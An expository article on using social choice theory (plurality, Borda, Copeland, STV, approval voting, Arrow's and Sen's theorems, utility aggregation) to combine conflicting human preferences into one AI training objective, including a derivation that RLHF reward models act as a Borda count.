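# Social choice and iterative voting for turning conflicting human preferences into one AI objective

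## Preferences, voting rules and the objective of an AI system

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of rules that turn many individual preferences into one collective decision or ranking. It began with a dispute in eighteenth-century France, where Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet disagreed about who should win an election with more than two candidates. The modern subject began in the 1950s with Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, a proof that no method of combining rankings of three or more candidates can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. AI researchers have taken up the theory because a chatbot or similar system serves many people who disagree about how it should behave, but its developers have to train it towards a single objective.

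### How an AI system gets its objective

In machine learning, an objective is the quantity that training is meant to maximise. This quantity is easy to write down for a chess program, but not for an assistant that answers open-ended questions. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual argument for learning it from people instead, that humans recognise acceptable behaviour far better than they can specify it. The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

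*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic procedure for training a language model on human preferences. Developers start with a model that has learned only from a large body of text, and collect outputs from it. Human annotators see a prompt with two outputs and pick the one they prefer, though some variants ask for a ranking or a score. The developers then train a reward model, usually a neural network, which takes an output and returns a number, so that the outputs annotators preferred tend to get higher numbers. Finally, the language model produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, normally with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

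Once trained, the reward model scores outputs that no annotator saw, in reply to prompts that no annotator read. Its scores stand in for the preferences of a population of users, of whom the annotators were a small sample. Each output gets a single number, so if six annotators in ten preferred one answer and four preferred the other, one answer must still score higher. That ordering is a collective decision, even if nobody thought of it as one. Halpern and colleagues note that hard enough training against the reward model turns even a small gap between two scores into a large shift in what the system does.

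### Ballots and voting rules

The options are what voters choose among. In RLHF they are usually a few outputs to one prompt, but the theory also allows them to be general ways of behaving, as in the example below. A ballot is what one voter submits. Depending on the rule, it may be a single option, a set of options or a complete ranking from best to worst. A profile lists what every voter prefers or reports, and a voting rule is a function that takes a profile and returns a winner or a set of winners. We assume that people report what they really prefer until we discuss manipulation.

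Five rules matter for what follows, all of them discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*. Plurality elects the option with the most first places and ignores the rest of each ranking. The Borda count uses the whole ranking, giving an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. Under approval voting, each voter marks every option she finds acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins.

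Copeland's rule compares every pair of options, and the option that more voters prefer wins the comparison. An option's score is its number of wins minus its number of losses. The single transferable vote (STV), also called instant runoff or ranked-choice voting when there is a single winner, eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers each of its ballots to the next remaining option on that ballot. This repeats until one option holds a majority. Any of these rules can produce a tie. In *Restricted Manipulation in Iterative Voting*, Grandi, Loreggia and colleagues (2013) break ties in the standard way, by fixing an order of the options in advance and choosing the tied option that comes first in it.

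The best-known standard for judging a voting rule also uses head-to-head comparison. It is based on the Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each other option. Some profiles have no Condorcet winner.

### One profile, three objectives

Suppose a company must decide how its assistant should respond when someone asks about the dose of a common painkiller. Option A is a full answer with warnings, option B is a short answer without them, and option C is asking who will take the drug. Twenty-five people rank the three options as follows.

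| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | A | C | B |
| 5 | B | A | C |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 5 | C | A | B |
| 3 | C | B | A |

A wins any tie it is in, and C wins a tie with B. The five rules give these results, assuming for approval voting that each voter approves of her top two.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first places) | 8 | 9 | 8 | B |
| Borda count (points) | 26 | 21 | 28 | C |
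| Copeland (wins minus losses) | +2 | −2 | 0 | A |
| STV (last round) | 13 | 12 | out | A |
| Approval of the top two | 18 | 12 | 20 | C |

The short answer without warnings wins under plurality voting with nine of 25 first-place votes. Thirteen people, more than half, rank it last.

In head-to-head contests, A beats B by 13 to 12, with support from the eight people who rank the options A, C, B and the five who rank them C, A, B. A also beats C by 13 to 12, with support from the same eight people and the five who rank the options B, A, C. A is therefore the Condorcet winner. C beats B by 16 to 9, so B loses to both other options, which makes it a Condorcet loser. Borda observed that plurality can elect such an option.

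Borda's rule picks C. An option's Borda score equals the total number of votes it receives across its head-to-head contests, which gives 13 + 13 = 26 for A, 12 + 9 = 21 for B and 12 + 16 = 28 for C. A wins both of its contests by one vote, while C loses to A by one vote and beats B by seven. Copeland's rule counts victories and ignores margins, so it picks A instead.

Changing the scale of points would not make A win. A and C have eight first places each, but C has twelve second places to A's ten, so C finishes ahead of A whenever a second place is worth anything. B wins if a second place is worth less than a ninth of a first place, and C wins otherwise (at exactly a ninth B and C tie, and the tie-break favours C). Everyone's preferred scoring scale therefore selects B or C, even though A beats both head to head.

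STV's result is less secure than its row in the table suggests, because it depends on how the rule handles ties. A and C tie for the fewest first places, and the tie-break eliminates C. Five of C's ballots pass to A and three to B, so A wins by 13 to 12. If the tie-break had eliminated A instead, all eight of A's ballots would have passed to C, and C would have won by 16 to 9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of STV that removes all tied options together, which would leave only B.

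Approval voting leaves the result open in another way, because a ranking does not determine which options a voter finds acceptable. If all 25 voters approve only their first choice, B wins, as under plurality voting. If they all approve their top two, C wins. If the voters who rank A second also approve of A and everyone else approves only their first choice, A wins with 18 approvals.

Different ways of counting the same 25 people's preferences have now given the company three different assistants to train, though nobody's preferences changed. If the company runs ordinary RLHF, it will not notice that it has chosen a counting method, but under idealised conditions fitting a reward model is very close to using a Borda count. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, treats the choice of method as a value judgment, which is hard to dispute here because the result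 depends on the method.

### When majorities go round in a circle

A smaller profile shows why a Condorcet winner may not exist. One voter ranks A, B, C; another ranks B, C, A; a third ranks C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The result is a majority cycle, even though each voter's ranking is consistent. Whichever option wins, two of the three voters would have preferred the same other option. Plurality, Borda and Copeland all produce a three-way tie here, so the tie-breaking order decides the winner.

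Cycles can arise without such perfect symmetry. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which majorities prefer A to B (by 12 to 11), B to C, and C to A. Three well-known voting rules each pick a different winner from these votes. Borda picks C, STV picks A, and ranked pairs, which here breaks the cycle by dropping the narrowest majority, picks B.

Researchers compare voting rules by their Condorcet efficiency, which is the share of profiles with a Condorcet winner in which a rule elects that winner. The measure excludes profiles without a Condorcet winner, which cycles can produce. Copeland's rule has an efficiency of 100 percent by construction, since an option that wins every pairwise contest has the highest possible score. No scoring rule can match that for three or more options, according to a theorem by Peter Fishburn reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,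 and the painkiller profile is one example of such a failure. How far a rule falls short has to be measured empirically. The result depends on the number of options and voters and on how the researcher generated the profiles, so a percentage means little without those details.

Theorists have not settled whether a rule *ought* to elect the Condorcet winner. The case in favour is that such an option is stable, because no challenger can defeat it in a straight majority vote. The best case against comes from the mathematician Donald Saari, and the 25 people above can illustrate it. Three people with the ranking A, C, B, three with C, B, A and three with B, A, C form a perfect cycle, so Saari would argue that their opinions cancel out and should not affect the result. If we set these nine aside, C beats A by 9 to 7 and B by 10 to 6 among the remaining sixteen. The Condorcet winner is now C, the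 option that Borda had already picked with all 25 people included. The argument depends on whether nine people who disagree in a symmetrical pattern have really expressed nothing. Someone who wants A first, C second and B third might reasonably object to having their ranking cancelled by those of two other people. But anyone who accepts the cancellation has to give up Condorcet's standard, because no rule can satisfy both in every profile.

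There is some evidence that the choice of voting rule matters less in practice than in theory. Michael Regenwetter and his colleagues, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, found that plurality, Borda and the Condorcet rules often agreed perfectly on data from a variety of real elections. The painkiller profile, with its one-vote margins, shows that the rules can disagree but not how often they do. But elections among parties and politicians differ from disputes about how an AI system should talk, so agreement among the rules in those elections is weak evidence that they would agree in such disputes.

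### Noise or conflict

The people in the example split 13 to 12 between A and C. How the company should interpret that result depends on why they split. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) contrasts two views of voting. On the noise reading, one option is better regardless of what anybody prefers, and each ballot is an imperfect estimate of which one. On the conflict reading, the voters want different things, and they vote to find a compromise.

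If disagreement is noise in people's judgments, more data will solve the problem. Condorcet's jury theorem shows this for a choice between two options. If voters judge independently and each has a better than even chance of being right, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. When each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 85 percent of the time with 25 voters and about 98 percent of the time with 101.

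With three or more options, the noise reading also supplies a voting rule, which is to choose the option that makes the ballots most likely. Conitzer and Sandholm show that this rule can be the Borda count. They assume that any given ranking with the right option first is twice as likely as one with it second, which is in turn twice as likely as one with it last. The likelihood of the whole profile is then proportional to 2 raised to the Borda score of the right option. For the 25 people that gives 2 to the power 28 for C and 2 to the power 26 for A, so the ballots are four times as likely if C is right as if A is. If rankings with the right option first are still twice as likely as the others, but second and last place are equally likely for it, the exponents become the plurality scores and the best estimate is B. If voters err independently and all in the same way, no assumption about their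 errors makes STV the rule that returns the best estimate. The company therefore still has to choose a rule, but it can do so by making an assumption about how people err, which it can at least test on questions with known answers.

If we read disagreement as a conflict of preferences rather than as error, there is no single correct preference to estimate. Asking a thousand more people would measure the split more precisely but would not resolve it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives everyday examples: one user likes a detailed answer that another finds too long, and a cautious answer that suits a safety-critical setting is tiresome in casual conversation.

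Standard RLHF nevertheless treats disagreement as noise, assuming a ground-truth reward function that human preferences reflect "up to noise", as Conitzer and colleagues put it. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that when several interpretations are valid, the way developers pool the judgments determines which of them the system can learn from. Some recent methods try to separate errors from real disagreement. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), for instance, filters out logically inconsistent labels as errors and models the remaining disagreement as a spread of possible scores. But it addresses a fairly mild kind of disagreement, in which one annotator rates a pair of outputs good and normal, another rates them good and bad, and both prefer the same output. That description does not fit the disagreement between people who rank A above C and those who rank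 C above A.

Asking people the same question again can help distinguish random error from a real conflict of values. Random error should make each person's answers vary, while a real conflict should leave each person consistent and the group divided. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend checks of this sort in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, but their results fit neither explanation neatly. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. In two datasets of human feedback, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in people's answers was systematic and leaned in a particular direction, so it does not average out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The outcome therefore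 depends heavily on whose answers are counted. The people removed may still have had views, however, since someone torn between two good considerations will also answer differently on different days. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that such answers carry part of a signal, and that many comparisons, especially those between a clearly better and a clearly worse output, probably rest on stable preferences.

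Repeating the question also fails to reveal when annotators interpret it differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical enough to act on. Each will answer consistently, so their ballots will look exactly like a conflict of values even though they answered different questions. In that case, the company needs to rewrite its instructions to annotators before it considers the voting rule.

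## Why social choice theory was proposed for AI systems with many stakeholders

Suppose the company has clarified its instructions and its 25 people still disagree about the painkiller question. Several researchers recommend social choice theory for such cases. They argue that a system shared by many people has only one way of behaving in any given situation (or one set of odds, if it answers at random), but those people disagree about what it should do. Any training method settles the disagreement somehow, so some people get more of what they want than others. The researchers conclude that developers should openly choose the rule for settling the disagreement, using criteria they can state and defend.

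The claim about training methods is hard to deny, since a reward model has to score one output above another even when annotators disagree. Halpern and colleagues add that the training obscures how this happens. But this doesn't show that the rule should come from voting theory, because the developer could instead try several training methods, look at how the resulting assistants behave, and keep the best. The developer alone would then judge which was best, and nobody else could tell whether their views had counted. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the developer owes the people who share the system a rule they can inspect.

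### Who made the case

Mahendra Prasad made an early version of the argument in 2018, which *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) lists among the field's conceptual frameworks. Because people do not universally agree on ethical values, Prasad proposed approval voting within a staged procedure drawn from John Rawls and Kenneth Arrow. In Rawls's version, people first agree on principles without knowing their own place in society. They then write a constitution under those principles, pass laws under the constitution, and apply the laws to particular cases. Prasad favoured approval voting because it treats majority rule as a matter of consent. A majority can consent to several options at once, and counting approvals never produces a cycle. As the painkiller profile showed, the weakness of approval voting is that the winner depends on where each voter draws the line between acceptable and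 unacceptable. Prasad also took from Condorcet the idea that institutions should first make voters as honest, altruistic, knowledgeable and independent-minded as possible, which would be hard to do with a pool of paid annotators.

Conitzer and colleagues applied the argument to RLHF after a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023. They expect a principled method to bring three benefits: a fairer system, because more people have a say; more accurate feedback on questions of truth, because diverse people are less likely to miss something; and broader acceptance of the result. The same vote will seldom improve both accuracy and fairness, because accuracy requires a question with a right answer and fairness matters most when there isn't one. Whether people would accept an assistant more readily because a vote had shaped it is an empirical question that the argument doesn't settle.

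By June 2026 there was enough work on the subject for a survey, in which Halpern and colleagues warn that classical social choice theory does not transfer unchanged to AI. Elections have a short list of candidates and a ballot from everyone who turns out, whereas a language model has effectively unlimited possible outputs and its developers see only a few comparisons from a few people. Users also interact only with the system trained on the reward model, not with the reward model itself, so a reward model that treats everyone fairly could still produce a system that does not.

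Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat the deployed system itself as a voting rule. They write it as f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y, where X is the user's input, each P is one stakeholder's preferences, and Y is the output. Many current systems have no input for stakeholders' preferences. Their example is a chatbot that helps school students find a university course. The education authorities want it to cover public and private institutions, parents' associations want it to include scholarships and admission requirements, and eight institutions each want to be featured prominently. When a student who likes thinking about video games asks what to study, the chatbot lists three computer science degrees. With the question held fixed, the chatbot turns ten sets of preferences into one outcome, as a voting rule does.

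This makes some standard conditions on voting rules testable. The participation condition, for example, requires that nobody gets a worse outcome by stating a preference than by staying silent. An auditor could run the system with and without each stakeholder's input and count how often the condition fails. The auditor could also compare the output with everyone's input to the output with none. If all the stakeholders prefer the latter, consulting them did harm. The proposed majority test is less sound. A system fails it by choosing an output when a majority prefers some other available output. In a majority cycle that is true of every output, so the system would fail because of the pattern in the voters' preferences, whatever it chose.

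Bachmann and colleagues also want collective decisions well before deployment. They identify eight points for making them, only one of which covers RLHF: whether to build the system, the training data, the labels, the architecture, the objective, fine-tuning, whether to deploy, and behaviour at runtime.

### Arrow's theorem

If developers should choose a rule by stated criteria, they need to know whether any rule can meet those criteria. Arrow's theorem concerns five conditions on rules that turn individual rankings into a collective ranking.

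- The rule works for every possible profile.
- The collective ranking is complete and transitive: it compares every pair of options, and if it puts A above B and B above C, it puts A above C.
- If everyone ranks A above B, so does the collective ranking (unanimity, or the Pareto condition).
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
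- There is no dictator, meaning no single person whose strict preferences always become the collective ones.

With at least two voters and at least three options, no rule meets all five.

Independence is the least familiar of these, and the painkiller profile shows how the Borda count violates it. In that profile, option C beat A by 28 points to 26. If three of the eight people who rank the options A, C, B move B up to second place, C falls to 25 points, B rises to 24, and A wins with 26. The collective order of A and C has reversed even though nobody changed their mind about those two options.

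The proof of the theorem shows that smaller and smaller groups are decisive. A group is decisive over a pair of options if the collective ranking of that pair always follows the group when its members agree on it, whatever everyone else thinks. By the unanimity condition, the group of all voters is decisive over every pair.

A group that can decide one pair of options against everyone else's opposition can decide every pair. Suppose the collective ranking puts A above B whenever the group does and everyone else disagrees. Now suppose the group ranks the options A, B, C and everyone else puts B first. The collective ranking has A above B because of the group and B above C by unanimity, so it has A above C by transitivity. The people outside the group could have ordered A and C either way, and by independence the collective ranking of A and C depends only on how individuals rank those two.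 The group is therefore decisive over A and C as well, and similar steps show the same for every other pair.

Suppose we split a decisive group into two parts. The first part ranks the options A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and everyone outside the group ranks them C, A, B. This is the three-voter majority cycle again, with groups in place of single voters. Both parts prefer B to C, so the collective ranking puts B above C. If it also puts A above C, the first part is decisive on its own, because only that part ranks A above C. If it doesn't, then B is above C and C is at least level with A, so B is above A. Only the second part ranks B above A, so the second part is decisive. Either way, a smaller group is decisive, and repeating the argument leaves one decisive person, the dictator.

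The theorem shows that no rule meets all the conditions on every profile, but not that any particular profile is hopeless or that all rules are equally bad. If the number of voters is odd, majority rule satisfies all the conditions when there are only two options. With more options, it still avoids cycles if the options lie along a line (from the shortest answer to the longest, say) and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite on either side.

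Conitzer and colleagues point to a similar theorem for methods that choose only a winner instead of a full ranking. Qiu proved that the impossibility also remains when the system learns from a random sample of people and questions, as in RLHF, and the conditions need only hold with high probability. Qiu traced it to a cyclic structure in the collective rankings that the method is allowed to return.

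The usual way to combine rankings without dictators, oligarchies or individual vetoes is to weaken independence of irrelevant alternatives, which Conitzer and colleagues describe as the general lesson of the literature. Plurality, Borda, Copeland's rule and STV all violate independence. (The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns voters who misreport their preferences, is a separate obstacle.) Violating independence is tolerable in an election among named candidates but more serious for a language model, because the "irrelevant" options are whatever other outputs the developers happened to sample. A poor output that nobody would choose can then change which of two good outputs scores higher.

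### Does the theorem make alignment impossible?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, infers from Arrow's theorem that there is no unique voting rule for aligning AI systems democratically, and from a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible".

The inference from Arrow's theorem is invalid because the theorem does not concern uniqueness. It shows that no rule meets all its conditions, and once a developer relaxes one of them, many rules become available. RLHF already relaxes one, since under idealised conditions a reward model ranks outputs as the Borda count would. Mishra is right that different rules can turn the same feedback into different systems, as in the painkiller profile, but this can be shown without a theorem. Mishra's own example swaps the plurality and runoff winners. When 30 percent of annotators rank three outputs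 1, 2, 3, another 45 percent rank them 2, 3, 1 and the rest rank them 3, 1, 2, plurality picks output 2. A runoff between the top two picks output 1, by 55 percent to 45.

Sen's theorem shows that no rule can guarantee both unanimity and a minimal form of individual rights whatever people's preferences are. The rights condition gives at least two people the final say over some pair of options that differ only in something private to them. Sen's original example involves a prude, a lewd man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, then to read it himself, and least of all for nobody to read it. The prude's right over his own reading rules out the prude reading it, and the lewd man's right over his own reading rules out nobody reading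 it. Both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man, so unanimity rules out the lewd man reading it, and no option remains.

In Mishra's AI version, two annotators judge three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not, and that its agenda is too complicated for either label. The first annotator ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and the second ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". These rankings do not produce Sen's contradiction. Both annotators prefer "complicated" to "fascist", and if the second has the final say between "complicated" and "not fascist", the result is "not fascist". That is the second annotator's first choice, so there is no statement that both prefer to it.

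Sen's theorem holds regardless of the example, but it applies more narrowly than Mishra suggests. The conflict over the book arises because each man has preferences about what the other reads. A developer can let each user decide private matters in their own conversations and accept that two users will occasionally both prefer some other arrangement. This violates unanimity in those unusual cases but still respects each user's private preferences. Neither theorem supports Mishra's claim that any system built with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect.

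Mishra recommends that developers publish their voting rule in the model card, the document that describes a model to outsiders. This is sound advice, because the rule affects the result and nobody can audit the result without it. Mishra also recommends aligning systems narrowly with particular groups of users. This does not avoid Arrow's and Sen's theorems, which apply to a group of two as much as to a whole population. It helps only to the extent that the people in a narrow group agree with one another.

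### Adding up utilities

Arrow's conditions ignore how strongly people hold their preferences. Thirteen of the 25 people would rather the AI give the full answer with warnings than ask who will take the drug, but they may hardly care, while the other twelve may care much more because they have small children at home. A 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi takes strength of preference into account, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes it as the technical argument that alignment researchers usually cite for aggregating preferences.

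Suppose each person's preferences among uncertain prospects obey the axioms of expected utility theory, so that a utility function Uᵢ represents them. Suppose the AI system's preferences obey the same axioms, everyone shares the same beliefs about what is likely, and the system prefers x to y whenever every person does. Then the system's utility must be a weighted sum,

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x),

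with fixed weights. The reason is roughly this. If two gambles give each person the same expected utility, unanimity (in a version that covers indifference) makes the system indifferent between them too, so its utility can depend only on the list of individual utilities. Expected utility is linear in probabilities, for the people and for the system, and a linear quantity that depends only on other linear quantities is a weighted sum of them, up to a constant.

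The theorem does not specify the weights. Harsanyi argued for equal weights, reasoning that a risk-neutral person with an equal chance of turning out to be anybody would choose them. But equal weights mean little until the utilities share a scale. For example, if output A is worth 1 to one user and 0 to another, and output C is worth 0.4 to the first and 0.5 to the second, A wins by 1 to 0.9. Doubling the second user's numbers makes C win by 1.4 to 1, but it changes none of the choices she would make, even between gambles, so her choices cannot show which set of numbers is right.

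One remedy is to rescale everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1. This looks like a technical step, but it is an ethical decision to give the person who hardly minds the same influence as the parent of small children. Sen showed that measuring the strength of each person's preferences does not avoid Arrow's impossibility result unless utilities can also be compared between people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts that some comparisons are reasonable but argues that each one needs a moral justification, which utility theory alone cannot provide.

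Ordinary RLHF data make this harder because an annotator who picks one output over another does not report how much better it is. Halpern and colleagues show that two populations can produce identical comparison data but differ in which output gives them more total welfare. Under some assumptions about the structure of preferences, collecting two comparisons from each annotator instead of one is enough to recover how preference types are distributed in the population. The developers would still have to decide what to maximise. For example, an output worth 2 to everyone has the same total utility as an output worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Multiplying the utilities instead of adding them, which is called Nash welfare, gives the first output a higher score.

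### What people can vote on

Conitzer and colleagues consider several alternatives to voting on individual outputs. In principle, people could vote on complete settings of a neural network's parameters, but nobody can form an opinion about billions of numbers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) identifies this as the complication in applying classical social choice results to AI. It replaces the parameter space with an "impact space" in which some existing results apply.

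People could also vote on written principles. In Constitutional AI, a language model gives feedback according to a list of principles, and Collective Constitutional AI drew such a list from the public. Principles are short enough to read, but people who all endorse "be helpful and avoid harm" may still split 13 to 12 over painkillers. Conitzer and colleagues also suggest treating the principles as the voters. The system would learn to rate outputs by each principle separately and then learn how to combine the ratings.

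Developers could also combine rankings or reward functions. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks the outputs to each prompt, and the developers merge the rankings with a voting rule they choose before training a reward model. In another, a model predicts how each of many kinds of people would rate an output, and the developers combine the predicted ratings. The second design can cover people who never saw the prompt, but it has to put their ratings on a common scale, which is the same difficulty Harsanyi faced.

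Whether people vote on each prompt or on the system's behaviour as a whole affects whose preferences are met. If the same 60 percent of people disagree with the same 40 percent on a hundred prompts, a majority vote on each prompt means the minority loses every time. A vote on the system's overall behaviour could produce a compromise that gives the minority its way on forty of them. Bachmann and colleagues discuss this as temporal fairness. In their chatbot example, a university that offers a suitable course but never appears in the answers would have grounds for complaint.

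### Voting on whole policies

In reinforcement learning, a policy specifies how likely the system is to take each action in each situation. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) worked out how to vote on policies. They assume that stakeholders agree on what the actions do but have different reward functions, and hence different favourite policies. Adding up the rewards is a problem because different people's rewards may be on different scales. Ranking all the policies and applying a voting rule would avoid this problem, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of situations.

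Their solution measures volume instead of counting policies. They describe each policy by how often it leads the system to take each action in each situation. The possible descriptions form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. A person's expected reward changes linearly across this solid, so the policies she likes less than a given one all lie on one side of a flat cut. The share of the volume on that side is the policy's rank for her, and stretching her reward scale does not change it. A policy's Borda score is the sum of these shares over all the people.

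Alamdari and colleagues use the same idea to give everyone a guarantee. They call a policy q-quantile fair if each person finds it at least as good as a share q of all policies, and they prove that a policy with q of at least 1/e, about 37 percent, always exists. The proof uses the centre of mass of the solid of policies, because any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. No higher q can be guaranteed in general. If three people each object to a different one of three actions, the best compromise takes each action a third of the time, and each person finds it at least as good as 4/9 of all policies. With more people and actions in the same pattern, this share falls towards 1/e. The centre of mass does not depend on anyone's preferences, so in practice the method searches for the policy with the highest q that the actual preferences allow.

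Familiar voting rules can be hard to compute in this setting. Finding the policy that the most people rank first is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can efficiently find it, or even a good approximation, in every case. Alamdari and colleagues used integer programming to get practical answers on small problems.

They tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time. Each person cares about certain warehouses and incurs a penalty when an incident occurs at one of them. The table shows averages over ten simulated cases, for five people with one warehouse each and for ten people with random sets of warehouses. A lower Gini index is better because it means less inequality, and a higher Nash welfare is better. Both measures use rewards rescaled to run from each person's worst policy to her best.

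| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Worst-off person first | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda count by volume | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Highest q for everyone | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

Maximising total reward did badly because it almost ignored one person, though the design of the test had much to do with this. The simulation drew the size of each person's penalties at random, and the scoring rescaled everyone to the same range, so it treated differences in size as meaningless. If one person's penalties were larger because an incident would hurt her more, a utilitarian would want the inspector to favour her warehouse. The experiment shows that the volume method copes with arbitrary scales, but it does not show whether real differences in scale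 are arbitrary. The method also shares Borda's dependence on irrelevant options, since adding an action that nobody wants changes the volumes and may change the winner.

### Objections to aggregating at all

Users with separate systems would not need to agree on matters that concern only themselves, such as tone or length, and a developer who forces a vote on these creates needless conflict. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a group choosing a restaurant, who can split up if their tastes differ sharply. But they add that a government adopting one system for all its citizens does not have that option, and that separate systems with different goals may come into conflict. Halpern and colleagues note that one user supplies too little data to train a separate model, so current methods adapt a shared one, and that close tailoring can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already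 think. Many requests also affect third parties. For example, a user who asks about a painkiller dose may be about to give the drug to someone else. Some limits therefore have to apply to every user's assistant, and people disagree about what those limits should be.

A different objection is that counting preferences does not make the result right. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes annotators who are mostly insensitive to some form of discrimination, so weighting them equally trains that insensitivity into the system. In another example, most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, which may show what they would enjoy but is poor evidence of what the model should do. The paper distinguishes the procedure for combining judgments from the standard that makes an outcome right, and treats people's answers as information about that standard.

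Social choice theory can accommodate part of this, because a rule need not weigh everyone equally. It could give copyright holders a veto, or give extra weight to the people an output would harm, but the reasons for either have to come from ethics or law, not from theorems about voting. Bachmann and colleagues also say they do not mean to reduce democracy to aggregation, and they leave room for deliberation before any vote. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also objects that optimising the combined preferences of humanity is computationally intractable and against the interests of every developer able to attempt it. This objection is strong against a single AI system that plans for the whole world, but much weaker against a vote on how a chatbot should answer.

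The hardest objection to answer is that somebody must decide who votes and on what before any voting rule can be applied. Conitzer and colleagues show how much the list of options matters. In their example, 52 percent of a group choosing where to eat prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. Its supporters split evenly, with 26 percent for each floor, and the Indian restaurant wins under plurality with 48 percent. Whoever writes the list can therefore decide the result, and for a language model that is the developer.

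The choice of voters matters just as much. Mishra reported in 2023 that about half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, probably because labour there was cheap. Qiu proved that, once the population is chosen, a majority vote on yes-or-no questions in a random sample comes close to the best result for that population, provided the sample is large enough for the range of behaviours the system could learn. This doesn't settle whether the population should be the paying users, a country's citizens or everyone the system affects. Bachmann and colleagues favour including everyone affected, and want a democratic body, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers, to set the weights of different groups, though someone would have to choose the council's members. In their formal model, Bachmann and colleagues also leave the developer off the list of stakeholders, reasoning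 that the developer ultimately decides what the system does with everyone else's input.

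## The voting rule hidden in reward-model training

The proof that reward-model training amounts to a Borda count under idealised conditions takes only a few steps.

### The loss and the theorem

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If r(y) is the score of output y, the probability that someone prefers y to z is

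σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of 1 gives about 73 percent. Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising a loss, which adds up the following term over all comparisons:

log(1 + e^(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected)))).

The term is close to zero when the preferred output scores far above the rejected one, and it grows steadily as the rejected output's score rises further above the preferred one's.

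Now suppose that the data are unlimited, that every pair of outputs comes up equally often, and that the model can give each output any score it needs. Write p(y, z) for the share of people who prefer y to z, and d for the gap r(y) − r(z). The pair then contributes

−p(y, z) log σ(d) − (1 − p(y, z)) log σ(−d)

to the loss, and the slope of this expression in d is σ(d) − p(y, z). At the minimum, a tiny change in any single score leaves the total loss level, so the slopes for each output y must cancel out over all its opponents z:

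Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ p(y, z).

The right-hand side is y's Borda score divided by the number of people. If we also count each output as tying with itself, which adds one half to both sides, the left-hand side becomes the same increasing function of the reward for every output. So one output has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The mathematics is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues recount that the equation appears in work from the 1920s by Ernst Zermelo, who assumed that the data follow the model. Later authors dropped that assumption, and Siththaranjan and colleagues then restated the result for RLHF.

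### The painkiller answers again

In the painkiller example, 52 percent of people prefer A to B, 52 percent prefer A to C, and 64 percent prefer C to B. On average, C is preferred to the other two options 56 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for A and 42 percent for B. Training therefore gives the highest reward to C, the question about who will take the drug, although a majority prefers A to each of the others.

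Solving the equations gives rewards of about 0.16 for C, 0.05 for A and −0.22 for B (only the differences matter). No three rewards can reproduce all three shares, and the best fit wrongly ranks C above A.

| Comparison | Actual share | Share implied by the fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 52% | 57% |
| A over C | 52% | 47% |
| C over B | 64% | 59% |

C's reward is only 0.11 higher than A's, but the next stage of training magnifies the difference. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, this stage multiplies the original model's probability of each output y by e^(βr(y)) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The number β is larger when the penalty for moving away from the original model is weaker. At β = 10 the odds of C against A nearly triple, and at β = 50 they rise about two hundredfold.

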